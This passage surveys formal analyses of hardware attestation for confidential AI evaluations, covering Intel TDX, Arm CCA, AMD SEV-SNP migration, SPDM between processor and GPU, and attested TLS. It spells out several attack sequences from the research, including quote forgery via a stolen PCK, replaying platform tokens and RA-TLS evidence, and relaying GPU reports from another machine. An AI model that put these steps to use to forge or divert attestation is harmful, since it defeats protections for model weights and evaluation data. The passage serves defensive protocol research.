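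Intel asked researchers for comments on TDX in August 2020, and Sardar, Musaev and Fetzer responded with a ProVerif model in *Demystifying Attestation in Intel Trust Domain Extensions via Formal Verification* (2021). While writing the model, they found discrepancies in Intel's documents, which *Inconsistencies in Specification of Intel TDX Remote Attestation* (Sardar, Musaev and Fetzer, 2022) sorts into unclear names, missing fields and contradictory information. For example, two names seemed to refer to the same structure, and a diagram of the guest's measurements omitted a field that identifies the owner's configuration. Engineers following different documents could hash different data.

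After settling these points, they proved that the attacker never learns the protocol's secret and that the report is authentic:

```
QuoteVerified(x)  ⇒  ∃ mac, tcbi.  CPUsentSMR(x, mac, tcbi)
```

Here x stands for everything the processor's MAC covers, including the guest's hash and the hash of its measurements, and tcbi describes the TDX module. The formula means that whenever the verifier accepts a quote, the processor has issued a report with the same contents. The model did not yet include the PCE or the certificate chain, and the paper listed freshness as future work.

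### The four properties and the results

The 2024 models cover provisioning, initialization and the attestation protocol itself. ProVerif checked four properties in each model. Integrity means the verifier accepts only evidence that the attester sent. Freshness rules out old evidence, and key secrecy means the attacker never learns the attestation-related keys. Authentication requires that the attester is the one the verifier meant to reach. The analysis also included sanity checks.

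They tested TDX twice. In one model the trusted computing base contained only the components that Intel said a guest had to trust. In the other it was the authors' corrected version. Sardar, Niemi and colleagues (2024), in *A Rollercoaster Ride on the Formal Analysis of Attested TLS*, set out the results for both vendors:

| Model | Integrity | Freshness | Key secrecy | Authentication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
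| TDX, Intel's claimed trusted computing base | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| TDX, corrected trusted computing base | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| CCA, platform token | Holds | Fails | Holds | Fails |
| CCA, realm token | Holds | Holds | Holds | Fails |

The models ignore side channels, such as leaks through timing or power use.

### Why initialization changed the result for TDX

The PCE is probably the component that Intel's claim left out. A diagram in an edition of Intel's white paper shows a guest trusting the TDX module, Intel's authenticated code modules, the quoting enclave and the processor hardware. The PCE does not appear, although it holds the key that certifies every quoting enclave on the machine. If the PCE is untrusted, the attacker may control it, and a forgery takes three steps:

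1. The attacker takes the PCK from the PCE.
2. It generates a key pair of its own and signs a certificate for it with the PCK.
3. It writes a quote containing the approved measurements and the verifier's nonce, and signs it with the new key.

The verifier accepts because it finds a complete chain of signatures up to Intel's root. Integrity fails because no processor reported those measurements, freshness fails because no genuine attester responded to the nonce, and key secrecy fails because the attacker has the PCK. In an evaluation, the developer would send its weights to a program the attacker chose.

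A model of the attestation protocol alone cannot reveal this attack, because it starts with a quoting enclave that already has a certified key and so contains no PCE for the attacker to control. Sardar, Fossati and colleagues stress that the violations appeared only after they added initialization. The 2021 proof was correct for its own model, but it took initialization for granted, and the quote's authority depends on that step.

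The corrected result still depends on the PCE behaving correctly. Both the PCE and the quoting enclave are SGX enclaves, so a developer who chooses TDX to avoid relying on SGX still relies on it for the evidence.

### Intel's revision of the white paper

The researchers reported the error, and in 2023 Intel published a white paper with a corrected diagram. The revision changed Intel's guidance on what customers should trust, which the proof had shown to be wrong.

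Intel replaced the old version with the new one at the same web address, without notice. According to the README, Intel did the same with its other TDX specifications. Sardar complained to Intel privately and then, in June 2023, on a public mailing list. The Internet Archive still has the 2021 edition. Two parties who base an evaluation on a vendor's description of its trusted computing base should keep their own dated copies of it, or they may later be unable to establish what they agreed to trust.

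### Why the platform token is not fresh

The platform token probably fails the freshness test because the verifier's nonce never reaches it. In the IETF's 2024 version of the CCA draft, the RMM asks the HES for a platform token and supplies a hash of RAK, not the nonce. An attacker can therefore record a platform token and replay it later, and the verifier cannot tell how old it is.

The nonce in the realm token limits how an attacker can reuse a recorded platform token. The attacker also needs a new realm token signed with the RAK that the platform token is bound to, and only the RMM should have that key. If the HES generates a new RAK at every boot and the RMM keeps it secret, the pair of tokens describes the machine's current boot. But if an old RAK leaked, or stayed in use after a firmware change, an attacker could combine a new realm token with a platform token describing firmware the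 machine no longer runs.

The draft calls this arrangement of two separately signed tokens the delegated mode. The IETF's 2026 version also describes a direct mode, in which the platform signs a token containing a hash of the realm's claims. If those claims include the nonce, as they do in the delegated mode, the platform's signature would also cover the nonce. A proof for the direct mode would need a new model.

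### Which machine answered

Authentication fails in every row of the table. The evidence shows that a genuine platform running code with the stated measurements answered, but not that it was the platform the verifier intended. In the earlier notation for sending secrets to the right enclave, Supply requires Ready(c, m, k). A TDX quote supports the measurement m and, through the guest's hash, the key k, but it does not establish which machine c is.

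That gap permits the diversion attack. A genuine TDX machine running the approved code in the attacker's laboratory would return a quote with a valid chain, the right nonce and the right measurements. Integrity, freshness and key secrecy may all still hold at that moment. Sardar, Niemi and colleagues mention misconfiguration as another cause of the same failure, so it can happen without an attacker.

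TDX quotes include a certificate for the PCK, which belongs to one platform. A verifier with a list of approved machines could check the certificate against that list, but the modelled flow checks only whether the certificate chain leads to Intel. Paradžik and colleagues found a related weakness in AMD's design, where the messages between a guest and the firmware are not specific to a platform.

### Work since 2024

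The formal specification project is complete. Sardar and colleagues are still studying what happens after the evidence arrives. Sardar also leads a project to verify a key broker, a service that stores secrets and releases them to enclaves whose evidence it has checked. A developer could store the key to its encrypted weights there. Intel has used the TDX model to help verify a virtual version of the security chip found in many computers, which runs in its own guest.

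The lack of authentication affects protocols that build on this evidence. Sardar (2025) analysed a draft design for attested TLS in ProVerif and found that it breaks TLS's authentication of the server. By April 2026, Sardar had a modular ProVerif model of attestation inside the TLS handshake, which used AI agents as the example application. The model represents CCA as a composite attester, which combines evidence from separate parts, and TDX as a layered attester, in which each layer attests to the next.

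Version 1.5 of the TDX module added live migration, which moves a running guest to another machine, and updates that replace the module while guests keep running. Sardar's diagram of the 2024 model has one machine and one TDX module throughout. With migration, a guest could answer the evaluator's challenge on one machine and process the questions on another. After an update, the quote would describe a module that is no longer there. The parties to a long evaluation would have to forbid migration and updates or ask for new evidence after each. A joint review by Intel and Microsoft that focused on these features also found flaws in the module's code, some of which allowed forged attestation data.

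## AMD SEV-SNP analysed in Tamarin

The TDX and CCA proofs did not establish which machine had answered the verifier. AMD's evidence, called an attestation report, contains a chip identifier that should show this. Paradžik and colleagues used Tamarin to model the commands that AMD's firmware offers to the host and to the virtual machines it protects. They found that an attacker could combine those commands to force the system into an undesirable state if a virtual machine was allowed to move between computers.

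### Attestation before SEV-SNP

In versions of AMD SEV before SEV-SNP, only the guest owner could meaningfully attest a guest, and only while it was launching. An evaluation has two parties who need evidence, so one would have had to rely on the other's claim. *Flexible remote attestation of pre-SNP SEV VMs using SGX enclaves* (Antonino, Derek and Wołoszyn, 2023) avoids this by making the guest owner an Intel SGX enclave. The enclave launches the guest on a separate AMD machine, checks it and gives it its secrets. Later, at the guest's request, the enclave issues an SGX-style proof on its behalf that any third party can check.

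Antonino and colleagues verified in Tamarin that these proofs are authentic and intact, even if the attacker has broken into other SGX and SEV machines. The trusted computing base is larger, however, because it includes two machines and two chip makers. The model also assumes that the SGX machine's set-up succeeded, and the error in Intel's claims about TDX came to light in the set-up phase. As a trial, they produced signed records tying a machine-learning model to the data and technique used to create it, with negligible overhead. SEV-SNP offers attestation to third parties directly, without the second machine.

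### The firmware interface

The firmware runs on a security processor inside AMD's chip, and the host's hypervisor sends it commands. To launch a guest, the hypervisor hands over the guest's initial memory page by page. The firmware adds each page to a running hash, which Powell (2022), in *AMD SEV-SNP Attestation*, simplifies to:

```
new digest = Hash(old digest, page, page metadata)
```

The final digest is the guest's measurement. If the owner supplies a signed block with the expected measurement and a policy, the firmware will not launch a guest that does not match.

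During launch the firmware also puts secret message keys into the guest's encrypted memory. The guest and the firmware use them to exchange encrypted messages, which the hypervisor carries but cannot read. Each message has a counter, so the firmware can reject messages that arrive twice or out of order. To request an attestation report, the guest sends 64 bytes of its own data, such as a hash of its public key and the client's nonce.

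A guest can also request a derived key, for example to encrypt files. AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) describes two main sources for such keys. One is the chip's attestation key, which ties the derived key to that machine. The other is a root key that belongs to the guest and moves with it.

To swap a guest out, the hypervisor has the firmware encrypt the guest's memory so the host can store it and restore it later. Live migration builds on swapping. Once all the memory is swapped out, a migration agent, which is itself a SEV-SNP guest, requests the guest's context from the firmware. The context includes the guest's keys, message counters and policy. The agent sends it to a trusted place, typically another agent on the destination machine, which passes it to the firmware there. The destination hypervisor then restores the memory and the guest resumes.

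AMD counts the agent as part of the guest's trusted computing base. The context includes the key that encrypts swapped memory, so a dishonest agent working with the host could read the developer's weights and the evaluator's questions.

### State machines, a rule and a lemma

The Tamarin model has five state machines. The guest, its owner and the migration agent have one each, and the firmware has two, one for launching guests and one for serving them afterwards. Their 43 rules allow any number of machines, guests and owners to act in any order. Paradžik and colleagues followed AMD's September 2023 specification and consulted published code where the specification was unclear. They wrote the security properties themselves because the specification defined none and AMD's white paper listed only low-level threats.

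One rule, simplified further here, describes a guest asking for a report:

```
rule Guest_requests_report:
  [ Guest('RUNNING', image, key, n), In(rd) ]
  --[ ReportRequest(image, rd) ]->
  [ Out(wrap(<'REPORT_REQ', rd>, n, key)),
    Guest('WAIT', image, key, n) ]
```

In this rule, a running guest receives data rd, labels it as a report request, and encrypts it under its message key with counter value n. The Out fact sends the ciphertext to the attacker, who controls the hypervisor. The rule consumes the "running" fact, so the guest cannot send another request until another rule handles the reply.

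A secrecy lemma for the migration agent's message key has this form:

```
∀ fw agent key #i #j.
   Install('MA', fw, agent, key)@i  ∧  KU(key)@j
   ⇒  ∃ #k.  Corrupt(key)@k  ∧  k < j
```

KU(key) means the attacker knows the key. If the firmware has installed a message key for a migration agent and the attacker knows that key, the attacker must have stolen it directly earlier, through one of the model's reveal rules. No sequence of launches, requests, swaps and migrations leaks it.

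Other keys depend on more secrets. A key derived from a migratable guest's root key stays secret unless the attacker has obtained that root key, the guest's message or swapping key, or the message key of the agent at either end of a migration. The proof takes 12,833 steps.

### Programs as fixed labels

A guest image is both a program that runs and data that the firmware hashes. To represent both directly, a modelling language would have to treat programs as data, and Paradžik and colleagues knew of no protocol verification tool that could. They instead gave each kind of image an arbitrary fixed label. In the model, the measurement is a hash of this label, and separate rules define what the program does.

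The model therefore assumes the link between the label and the behaviour. The attacker can steal secrets from some images but cannot alter an image and launch the result. In AI evaluations, however, the approved program may run code that the developer and the evaluator upload later. A model with fixed labels can't show what a malicious upload would do, so the analyst would have to write rules for each kind of upload or analyse the program by other means.

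### Getting the proofs to finish

A guest can request any number of reports, and the host can swap it out any number of times, so Tamarin's search can follow these loops forever. The analysis therefore adds 58 helper lemmas. Some, proved by induction, state that each loop has an entry point. Others state facts that hold on every pass, such as that the guest's message counter is always even, because each request and its reply together add two.

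Most of the helper lemmas are used to prove that honest parties never encrypt two messages with the same key and counter value, unless the attacker already knows the key. The cipher is unsafe when a key and counter value are reused together, so the model lets the attacker read one of the two messages. Swapping makes the proof hard, because a host that could restore an old copy of the guest would also restore its old counter. The team had to show that after every swap the firmware's counter either equals the guest's or is exactly two ahead. Their proof scripts steer Tamarin towards steps where it can use these lemmas.

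The researchers then removed protections to test whether the proofs needed them. When the firmware skipped its check on restored memory, Tamarin found a rollback attack that reused a key and counter. An attacker who could replay messages between migration agents could obtain a guest's message key. The main model assumes a channel between agents that prevents replay, but AMD's specification doesn't cover the security of the transfer, so whoever writes the migration agent must provide that channel.

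The finished analysis runs automatically in about six hours on a 16-core server. Paradžik and colleagues would like to rule out counter reuse once and then work with a simpler model, but found no automated tool that supports this.

### Results

The model has 114 properties, of which 42 concern security. The rest are helper lemmas and checks that the model can run normally.

| Group | Properties | Outcome |
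|---|---|---|
| Secrecy of keys | 13 | All hold |
| Agreement between guests or agents and firmware | 18 | 4 fail |
| Freshness | 5 | All hold |
| Attestation reports | 6 | 1 fails, and 1 holds only if migration agents compare firmware versions |

All properties stated for guests with migration disabled hold. For guests that are allowed to migrate, a report still comes from the chip it names, and the properties that fail concern where the guest was running when it requested the report.

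### Messages that do not name a machine

The request in the rule above contains a label and some data, but nothing that identifies the computer. The message key and counters travel with a migrating guest, so the destination's firmware can decrypt a request that the guest made before it left. An attack on the integrity of the report uses this:

1. The owner supplies an image and a policy that allows migration, and the firmware on machine A launches the guest.
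2. The guest asks for an attestation report. The attacker holds the request back.
3. The attacker has the firmware swap the guest out and export its context.
4. The agent on machine A sends the context to the agent on machine B. The firmware there imports it and restores the guest.
5. The attacker delivers the old request to machine B. The key and counter are right, so the firmware signs a report with machine B's chip identifier and firmware version.
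6. The owner checks the report and finds it valid.

The owner now believes that the guest was on machine B when it asked for the report, although it was on machine A. The damage is partial, because the measurement and the guest's own data are still correct. Paradžik and colleagues proved the weaker property that a guest did request the report, though perhaps not on the machine named in it.

The four other attacks follow the same pattern. The guest requests a report or a derived key, and either the request reaches the firmware on the wrong machine or the firmware's reply reaches the guest after the guest has moved. The team had not expected any of these properties to fail.

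Giving the guest a new message key after each migration would stop all five attacks in the model. The team hesitated to recommend this because the firmware would have to change the guest's memory on every import, and they could not see how to do that without restarting the guest.

### Passing off outdated firmware as current

Even that repair would not stop a simpler deception. Suppose a cloud company runs an evaluation on a machine whose firmware has a known vulnerability:

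1. Just before the guest asks for a report, the company migrates it to an up-to-date machine.
2. The guest asks, and the firmware there signs an accurate report.
3. The company migrates the guest back to the vulnerable machine.

The parties see up-to-date firmware in every report, even though the secrets spend most of their time on the vulnerable machine. The earlier requirement for sending secrets, Supply ⇒ Ready(c, m, k), does not rule this out, because Ready records only where the enclave created its key. If guests can migrate, the analyst must also require that the enclave has not left machine c.

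The version numbers in the report do not solve the problem either. Powell recommends checking the committed version, which is the lowest firmware version the host can roll back to, but it applies only to the machine that produced the report. Another field gives the version at launch, for owners who care whether the guest once ran on particular firmware. AMD defines it as the version when the guest was launched or imported, so after a migration it may not show the original machine's version.

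The migration agent could refuse to send a guest to a machine with older firmware. AMD makes agents responsible for enforcing the guest's migration policy but does not specify what the policy should contain, so an agent that never compares firmware versions still complies with the specification. When Paradžik and colleagues required both machines to have the same firmware version, the attack was no longer possible in the model. They asked AMD to specify the policy and to state what the chip identifier and firmware version in a report guarantee when migration is enabled.

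An attestation report on a migratable guest identifies its migration agent, and AMD advises checking the agent's own report too. The parties then know which agent they have, but they still need to read its code to learn which migrations it allows.

### Limits of the model

The model assumes that a chip's firmware version never changes, whereas real hosts can update firmware while guests are running. It allows at most two migrations per guest and leaves out guest-assisted migration. In the model, all derived keys come from the guest's root key and all reports are signed with the chip-specific key, so the proofs do not cover provider-specific keys.

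The model also omits memory encryption and the table that records which guest owns each page, so the results do not cover physical attacks on AMD's memory protection. The team did not test the attacks on hardware because that would have required a malicious hypervisor and a guest driver that both supported SEV-SNP migration, and no open-source hypervisor did. They do not claim that the attacks directly affect deployed systems.

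### AMD's specification since the analysis

The team disclosed its findings to AMD. The revision histories for October 2024 and January 2025 list no change to the migration policy, and message keys and counters still move with the guest in the January text. One addition, which lets the host itself request a report on a guest, affects the attestation properties. Such a report has a special value in one field and zeros in place of the guest's data, so a client that checks for its nonce will reject it.

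The *Releases* page for Google's report-checking library describes a later revision, 1.58, which adds "mitigation vectors" for the guest's launch and for the current time. Their names suggest that they record which security fixes were in place. The guest policy also has a new bit that disables the swapping commands, which should block migration through an agent.

AMD has been planning a different way to migrate guests on Linux. *SNP Live Migration with guest-memfd & mirror VM* (Gupta, 2024) proposes a helper that runs inside the guest's own protected context. The two ends would use attestation to check each other before exchanging migration keys. The helper could then reject outdated firmware, though the slides do not specify a policy. Linux support was still incomplete in June 2026, when Patra (2026), in *KVM*, proposed that Linux's built-in hypervisor reject attempts to move a SEV-SNP guest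 even within one host.

The developer and the evaluator can avoid the attacks in the model by insisting on a policy that forbids migration agents. Both can check the policy in the attestation report. They should also inspect the approved code for export requests, because a guest without an agent may still be able to export itself. AMD's overview of migration rules this out, but its description of the export command allows it if the guest's most privileged software makes the request.

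## The link between processor and AI accelerator: analyses of SPDM

The evidence from Intel, Arm and AMD described so far covers a processor and the virtual machine running on it. A large model does most of its computing on a graphics processing unit (GPU), a separate device with its own memory, and the weights must be in plaintext there while the model runs. The host controls the connection between the processor and the GPU, so it could replace the GPU with a device that copies the weights, or record the traffic to a genuine GPU. The enclave therefore has to authenticate the GPU and encrypt what it sends there. For this, NVIDIA's GPUs use the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard from DMTF, an industry body whose members include AMD, Intel and NVIDIA.

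### How SPDM works

Cremers, Dax and Naska, in *Formal Analysis of SPDM*, a paper from the 2023 USENIX Security conference, describe a protocol between a requester, which starts each exchange, and a responder, which answers. In an evaluation the requester is NVIDIA's driver inside the enclave, and the responder is the GPU. A run has up to five steps:

1. The manufacturer gives the device an identifier and keys. These may be a key pair with a certificate, or keys that the device shares in advance with particular partners.
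2. The requester asks which protocol versions, capabilities and algorithms the device supports, and the two settle on a common set.
3. The requester fetches the device's certificate and sends a random challenge. The device signs the challenge together with a transcript of the conversation.
4. The requester sends a nonce and asks for measurements, such as hashes of the device's firmware. The device returns them, with a signature if the requester wants one.
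5. The two agree on session keys and encrypt their later messages.

The requester may go straight from step 2 to step 5.

With certificates, step 5 is a Diffie-Hellman exchange much like the one in TLS. The requester sends g^a, a nonce and half of a session identifier. The device replies with g^b, its own nonce and half-identifier, a signature and a MAC. The signature and the MAC both cover a transcript called TH1, and a pair of finish messages then confirms a longer one, TH2:

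```
TH1 = negotiation, hash(device certificate), key exchange
TH2 = TH1, hash(requester certificate), finish
```

The requester's certificate appears in TH2 only if the device requests mutual authentication. By default the device does not, so it does not verify the requester's identity.

In the pre-shared-key mode, both ends derive the session secrets from a symmetric key they already hold, without a Diffie-Hellman exchange or signatures. A correct MAC shows that the sender holds the key. The device may leave out its nonce, and the handshake then ends after one message in each direction.

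### Why proofs about TLS do not carry over

Researchers have analysed TLS 1.3 extensively, but Cremers and colleagues stress that this work gives no guarantee for SPDM. A symbolic proof holds only for the protocol it models, and SPDM is different and more complicated. An SPDM requester can return to the negotiation at any time, open several sessions in parallel and fetch certificates between them. SPDM also keeps several transcripts, each with its own selection of messages. For example, a request for measurements clears the transcript that the challenge uses. Before 2023, the only public security analysis of SPDM was a three-page section in a DMTF white paper.

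Cremers and colleagues spent six to seven person-months on the models, working from almost 200 pages of prose. They stored the transcripts as unordered collections of messages and proved helper lemmas about what each transcript could contain. Tamarin still could not process the whole protocol, so they split it into four models. One covers device attestation, and the other three cover sessions based on certificates, pre-shared public keys and pre-shared symmetric keys.

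The hardest property to prove was forward secrecy, which means that an attacker who steals a session key cannot work out earlier ones. One attempt ran out of memory on a server with 756 GB. The proof succeeded only after the team limited each party to taking each step once per session.

### What the four models prove

The attacker controls the network in every model. In the certificate model, it can also obtain a valid certificate that names an honest device but contains the attacker's own key. It never learns keys that the parties shared in advance. In the analysis of forward secrecy, it can also steal session keys.

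| Model | Properties proved |
|---|---|
| Device attestation | Authentication of the device; integrity and origin of signed measurements |
| Sessions with certificates | Authentication of the device; mutual authentication; secrecy of the handshake key |
| Sessions with pre-shared public keys | Mutual authentication; secrecy of the handshake key |
| Sessions with pre-shared symmetric keys | Mutual authentication; secrecy of the handshake key |

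The claim about measurements is a correspondence property. In simplified form:

```
MeasurementAccepted(pk, x)  ∧  HonestKey(R, pk)  ⇒  MeasurementSent(R, x)
```

If the requester accepts a signed response x under the public key pk, and pk really belongs to device R, then R sent x earlier. The second condition is needed because of the false certificates. For a GPU, the proof therefore relies on NVIDIA certifying only keys that its own chips hold.

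If the requester has not authenticated itself, the device has no guarantee that the session is secret, because anyone could have opened it. A GPU in this default mode cannot authenticate the enclave using it, so the enclave has to do the checking.

Splitting the protocol also meant that no model includes both measurements, which are only in the attestation model, and sessions. As a result, none of the models can show that the device with the approved firmware is also the device holding the session keys that protect the weights.

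Cremers and colleagues also listed several weaknesses in the design. SPDM authenticates keys rather than devices, and it cannot check that a key belongs to a particular hardware identifier. Each end contributes only two bytes to the session identifier, so a device that omits its nonce in the pre-shared-key mode is open to replay. Manufacturers may define their own messages, which could break the protocol's guarantees if they reuse its secrets. The protocol includes a command for installing certificates remotely, which the standard does not forbid by default.

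### An attack that combines two modes

Separate models cannot reveal an attack that starts in one mode and finishes in another. In 2023 the team thought a complete model was beyond any existing method. They later built one, in *Breaking and Provably Restoring Authentication* (2024), and Tamarin found an attack that completely breaks authentication in the pre-shared-key mode. It works on a device that supports both that mode and the ordinary key exchange:

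1. The attacker has no credentials. It starts an ordinary Diffie-Hellman key exchange, and the two ends derive a shared handshake secret.
2. The attacker then sends the finish message that belongs to the pre-shared-key mode. This message contains a MAC but no signature, and the MAC key comes from the handshake secret, which the attacker knows.
3. The device finds the MAC correct and accepts the attacker as a holder of the pre-shared key.

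In the pre-shared-key mode, the MAC is good evidence because nobody can derive the handshake secret without the key, so the earlier proof for that mode was correct. But real devices can run both modes. The team carried out the attack on SPDM's reference implementation, and DMTF registered it as a critical vulnerability with a severity of 9 out of 10. With the fix, the device rejects a finish message from a different mode than the one that opened the session. The team then proved the repaired protocol secure as a whole, including against attacks across its modes, and DMTF adopted the fix in the standard and the reference implementation.

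A GPU that supports only certificates is not exposed to this attack. But both analyses cover version 1.2, and Lattice's *What is SPDM?* already mentions implementations of version 1.4. The proofs do not automatically extend to later versions.

### What is public about GPU attestation

NVIDIA has published overviews, patents, a kernel driver and attestation tools, but no full specification of its confidential computing system. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the design in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by intercepting messages between the driver and an H100 GPU. Much of the system remains closed, including the firmware. An NVIDIA talk and the company's patents differ on which of the GPU's internal processors handles attestation.

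The driver opens an SPDM session with the GPU while the GPU starts up. The driver and GPU derive 44 keys from the session's master secret, for different channels and directions. Because the GPU cannot read the enclave's private memory, each side encrypts its data and puts it in an unprotected buffer for the other side to read.

*EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) describes how a verifier inside the enclave attests the GPU. The verifier sends a nonce, and the GPU returns a report signed with an attestation key that it derives from a secret in the chip and measurements of its firmware. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates to NVIDIA's root, asks an NVIDIA server whether any has been revoked, and compares the measurements with reference values from another NVIDIA service. If these checks pass, the user can switch the GPU to its "ready" state. *Challenging the Boundaries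 of Confidential Computing for AI* (CENSUS, 2025) points out that the attestation report does not show this state. A remote party therefore has to rely on the enclave's code to run the check before it sends anything.

A proof about SPDM covers the agreement on the master secret but not what NVIDIA's software does with the 44 keys. Gu and colleagues found that the driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU but leaves the queue's bookkeeping in plaintext, which a host could alter to reorder, repeat or drop commands. They could not determine how well the closed-source CUDA software, which moves model weights and other user data, protects its traffic.

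For models that need several GPUs, the H100's multi-GPU mode encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs but leaves traffic between GPUs unencrypted. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a newer system that encrypts both.

### Two valid reports from different machines

The developer now has two pieces of evidence to check, one from the processor and one from the GPU. Both can be valid even though the weights will go to some other device:

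1. The developer sends a nonce to an approved enclave on machine A, which includes it in its evidence.
2. The enclave asks its GPU for a report on the same nonce. The host forwards the request to a genuine GPU in machine B.
3. That GPU signs a report, and the host passes it back.
4. The developer finds two valid certificate chains, the right measurements and the right nonce, and releases the weights.
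5. The enclave sends the weights to the device attached to machine A, which may be an imitation that hands them to the host.

The shared nonce shows that both signatures are recent, but not that the signers are connected. The attack succeeds if nothing ties the GPU's report to the SPDM session that carries the weights. In the notation used earlier, with g for the GPU and s for a session, the developer needs:

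```
AcceptPair(D, m, k, g)
  ⇒  ∃ c s.  Ready(c, m, k)  ∧  Reported(g)  ∧  Session(c, m, g, s)
```

Checking the two reports separately supports only Ready and Reported. Session means that the enclave with measurement m on machine c shares its session keys with the same GPU that produced the report. Even if Session holds, a host could divert the session to a genuine GPU in another building, so the parties would also need a list of approved GPUs.

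*New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (Goodin, 2025) says that NVIDIA's attestation reports are not bound to a specific virtual machine. In the TEE.fail attack, researchers used a valid report from a GPU they controlled to impersonate another GPU. They had also extracted an Intel attestation key, so they could forge the processor's evidence and did not have to bypass an honest enclave.

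A verification service may check both the enclave and the GPU without establishing that they are connected. Intel (2026) describes a "composite" check in its Trust Authority service, which collects independent evidence from each. Intel verifies the enclave's evidence, NVIDIA's service normally verifies the GPU's, and Intel puts both results in one signed token. The GPU's server may be "local or remote", so the token alone does not show that the GPU is attached to the enclave.

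Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues (2026), engineers at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, propose a common format for such results in *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*. The format includes an optional field for recording whether all the components are "provably bound to each other". The field's value can be "unknown", and the draft does not specify how a verifier should establish the binding. The draft also assumes that the hardware never changes after set-up and that GPUs do not share confidential data directly, which excludes the usual way of running a model too large for one GPU. The draft is an individual submission to the IETF, and no working group had adopted it as of May 2026.

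One possible remedy is for the enclave's measured code to verify the GPU over its own SPDM session, then include a hash of the GPU's report in the processor's evidence alongside the enclave's public key. Schambach and colleagues built a system that implements part of this approach. In their system, software covered by the processor's evidence requests the GPU's attestation, and a separate service releases secrets only after receiving both reports. In both designs, the link between enclave and GPU depends on the enclave's code, whose behavior a symbolic model can only assume.

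Intel and AMD are moving part of this job into the processor. Under their "trusted I/O" designs, a trusted component authenticates the device through SPDM, and the hardware then lets that device read the enclave's memory directly. According to Gu and colleagues, Linux added initial support for these designs in version 6.19, but NVIDIA's driver 590 still used the unprotected buffers on both Hopper and Blackwell GPUs.

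No published formal model appears to cover the joint evidence of a CPU enclave and a GPU. *TrustMee* (2026) offers a way to build a verifier from separate components for different kinds of evidence. In one example, a component checks that a policy is bound to the virtual machine. A verifier for GPUs would need a similar check, and a formal model would have to prove that the check is sufficient. That model would have to combine the processor's attestation with SPDM's measurements and sessions, and each half has already pushed Tamarin close to its limits. Cremers and colleagues found no existing theorem that would let them prove SPDM's parts separately and then combine the results. The modellers would also have to reconstruct the parts of the GPU's design that NVIDIA has not published.

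## Attested TLS and attacks that divert the client to another machine

Before a developer sends its weights over a TLS connection, it needs to know that the connection ends inside the program that the attestation evidence describes. In attested TLS, the enclave sends this evidence during the handshake or soon afterwards.

### Evidence before, during or after the handshake

Sardar, Niemi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Formal Analysis of Attested TLS*, group the designs by when the hardware signs the evidence.

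In pre-handshake attestation, the enclave obtains signed evidence before any client connects. It can reuse this evidence for every connection, so clients wait no longer than with ordinary TLS. But the evidence cannot contain a client's nonce, because no client has sent one yet, and it describes the enclave's state only at the time of signing.

In intra-handshake attestation, the client includes a nonce in its ClientHello, and the hardware signs evidence containing the nonce before the enclave sends its Certificate message. This takes no extra round trip, but it requires extending TLS messages.

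In post-handshake attestation, the client and server complete an ordinary handshake, and the client then asks for evidence over the encrypted connection. This adds a round trip, but it leaves the handshake unchanged and lets the client ask for evidence again later.

### The messages of RA-TLS and TLS-a

Intel's RA-TLS is a pre-handshake design. Sardar, Niemi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Validation of TLS 1.3 Formal Model and Vulnerabilities in Intel's RA-TLS*, call it the most popular attested TLS protocol for confidential computing. Gramine and Open Enclave, two open-source toolkits for enclave software, both use it. Below, AK is the hardware's attestation key, EK is the enclave's ephemeral key, and m stands for the measurement and other reported state:

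```
Before any connection:
  evidence          = sign(privAK, <hash(pubEK), m>)
  cert              = sign(privEK, <pubEK, evidence>)

In each handshake, after the two hello messages:
  Certificate       = cert
  CertificateVerify = sign(privEK, transcript)
```

In ordinary TLS, a certificate authority signs the server's certificate. In RA-TLS, the enclave signs its own certificate, so the client relies on the evidence inside it. The client checks the hardware's signature on the evidence, compares m with the approved value and confirms that the evidence contains the hash of EK. CertificateVerify then shows that the server holds the private half of EK.

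TLS-a is an IETF draft, also known by its file name, draft-fossati-tls-attestation. Tschofenig, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Using Attestation in Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security*, describe an intra-handshake design. In its attestation-only mode, with the message formats simplified, a handshake runs:

```
  ClientHello       = usual contents, nonce n
  evidence          = sign(privAK, <n, hash(pubEK), m>)
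  Certificate       = sign(privEK, <pubEK, evidence>)
  CertificateVerify = sign(privEK, transcript)
```

The main change from RA-TLS is that the evidence includes the client's nonce. The ephemeral key still signs the handshake. The draft also has a mode that adds an ordinary certificate.

### Replaying RA-TLS evidence

In the 2024 analysis, Sardar and colleagues first compared an existing ProVerif model of TLS 1.3 with the standard and found that the model skipped a step in deriving the main secret. The model's developers acknowledged and fixed the errors. After a simple extension, the old model ran for a month on a high-end server, so Sardar's team wrote a new one. Intel's description of RA-TLS was incomplete and assumed TLS 1.2, so the team filled the gaps using the code and advice from other engineers.

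Their freshness property is injective, so each time a client accepts evidence, a server must have sent it separately:

```
inj-Accepted(evidence)  ⇒  inj-Sent(evidence)
```

ProVerif found a violation in 1.7 seconds:

1. The attacker connects to the enclave and receives its certificate. The trace records one Sent event.
2. Two clients start handshakes, and the attacker answers both.
3. The attacker gives each client a copy of the certificate. The trace records two Accepted events.

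In this model, the client accepts the evidence before checking the signature in CertificateVerify. The attacker in the trace therefore could not complete either handshake without the private ephemeral key. If that key leaks, server authentication also fails, and the attacker can impersonate the enclave with old evidence. The attacker may have years to do this, because Gramine's certificates were valid until the end of 2030, and those from Open Enclave and Intel's SGX libraries until the end of 2050.

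Shorter lifetimes would reduce the damage. A client could also store a hash of all the evidence it has seen and reject repeats, but then it could not reconnect normally to an unchanged enclave. The team preferred to include the random number from the ClientHello in the evidence, which makes RA-TLS an intra-handshake protocol. With this change, ProVerif proved freshness even with a leaked ephemeral key, although server authentication still failed in that case. Sardar and colleagues report that Intel acknowledged the vulnerabilities.

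### Adding the machine's identity to the model

The 2024 analysis found that RA-TLS authenticated the server as long as the ephemeral key stayed secret. That property required some server to have taken part in the same session, but did not specify which machine the server was on. In *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, presented at the AsiaCCS security conference in 2026, Sardar and colleagues tested whether the client had reached the right server.

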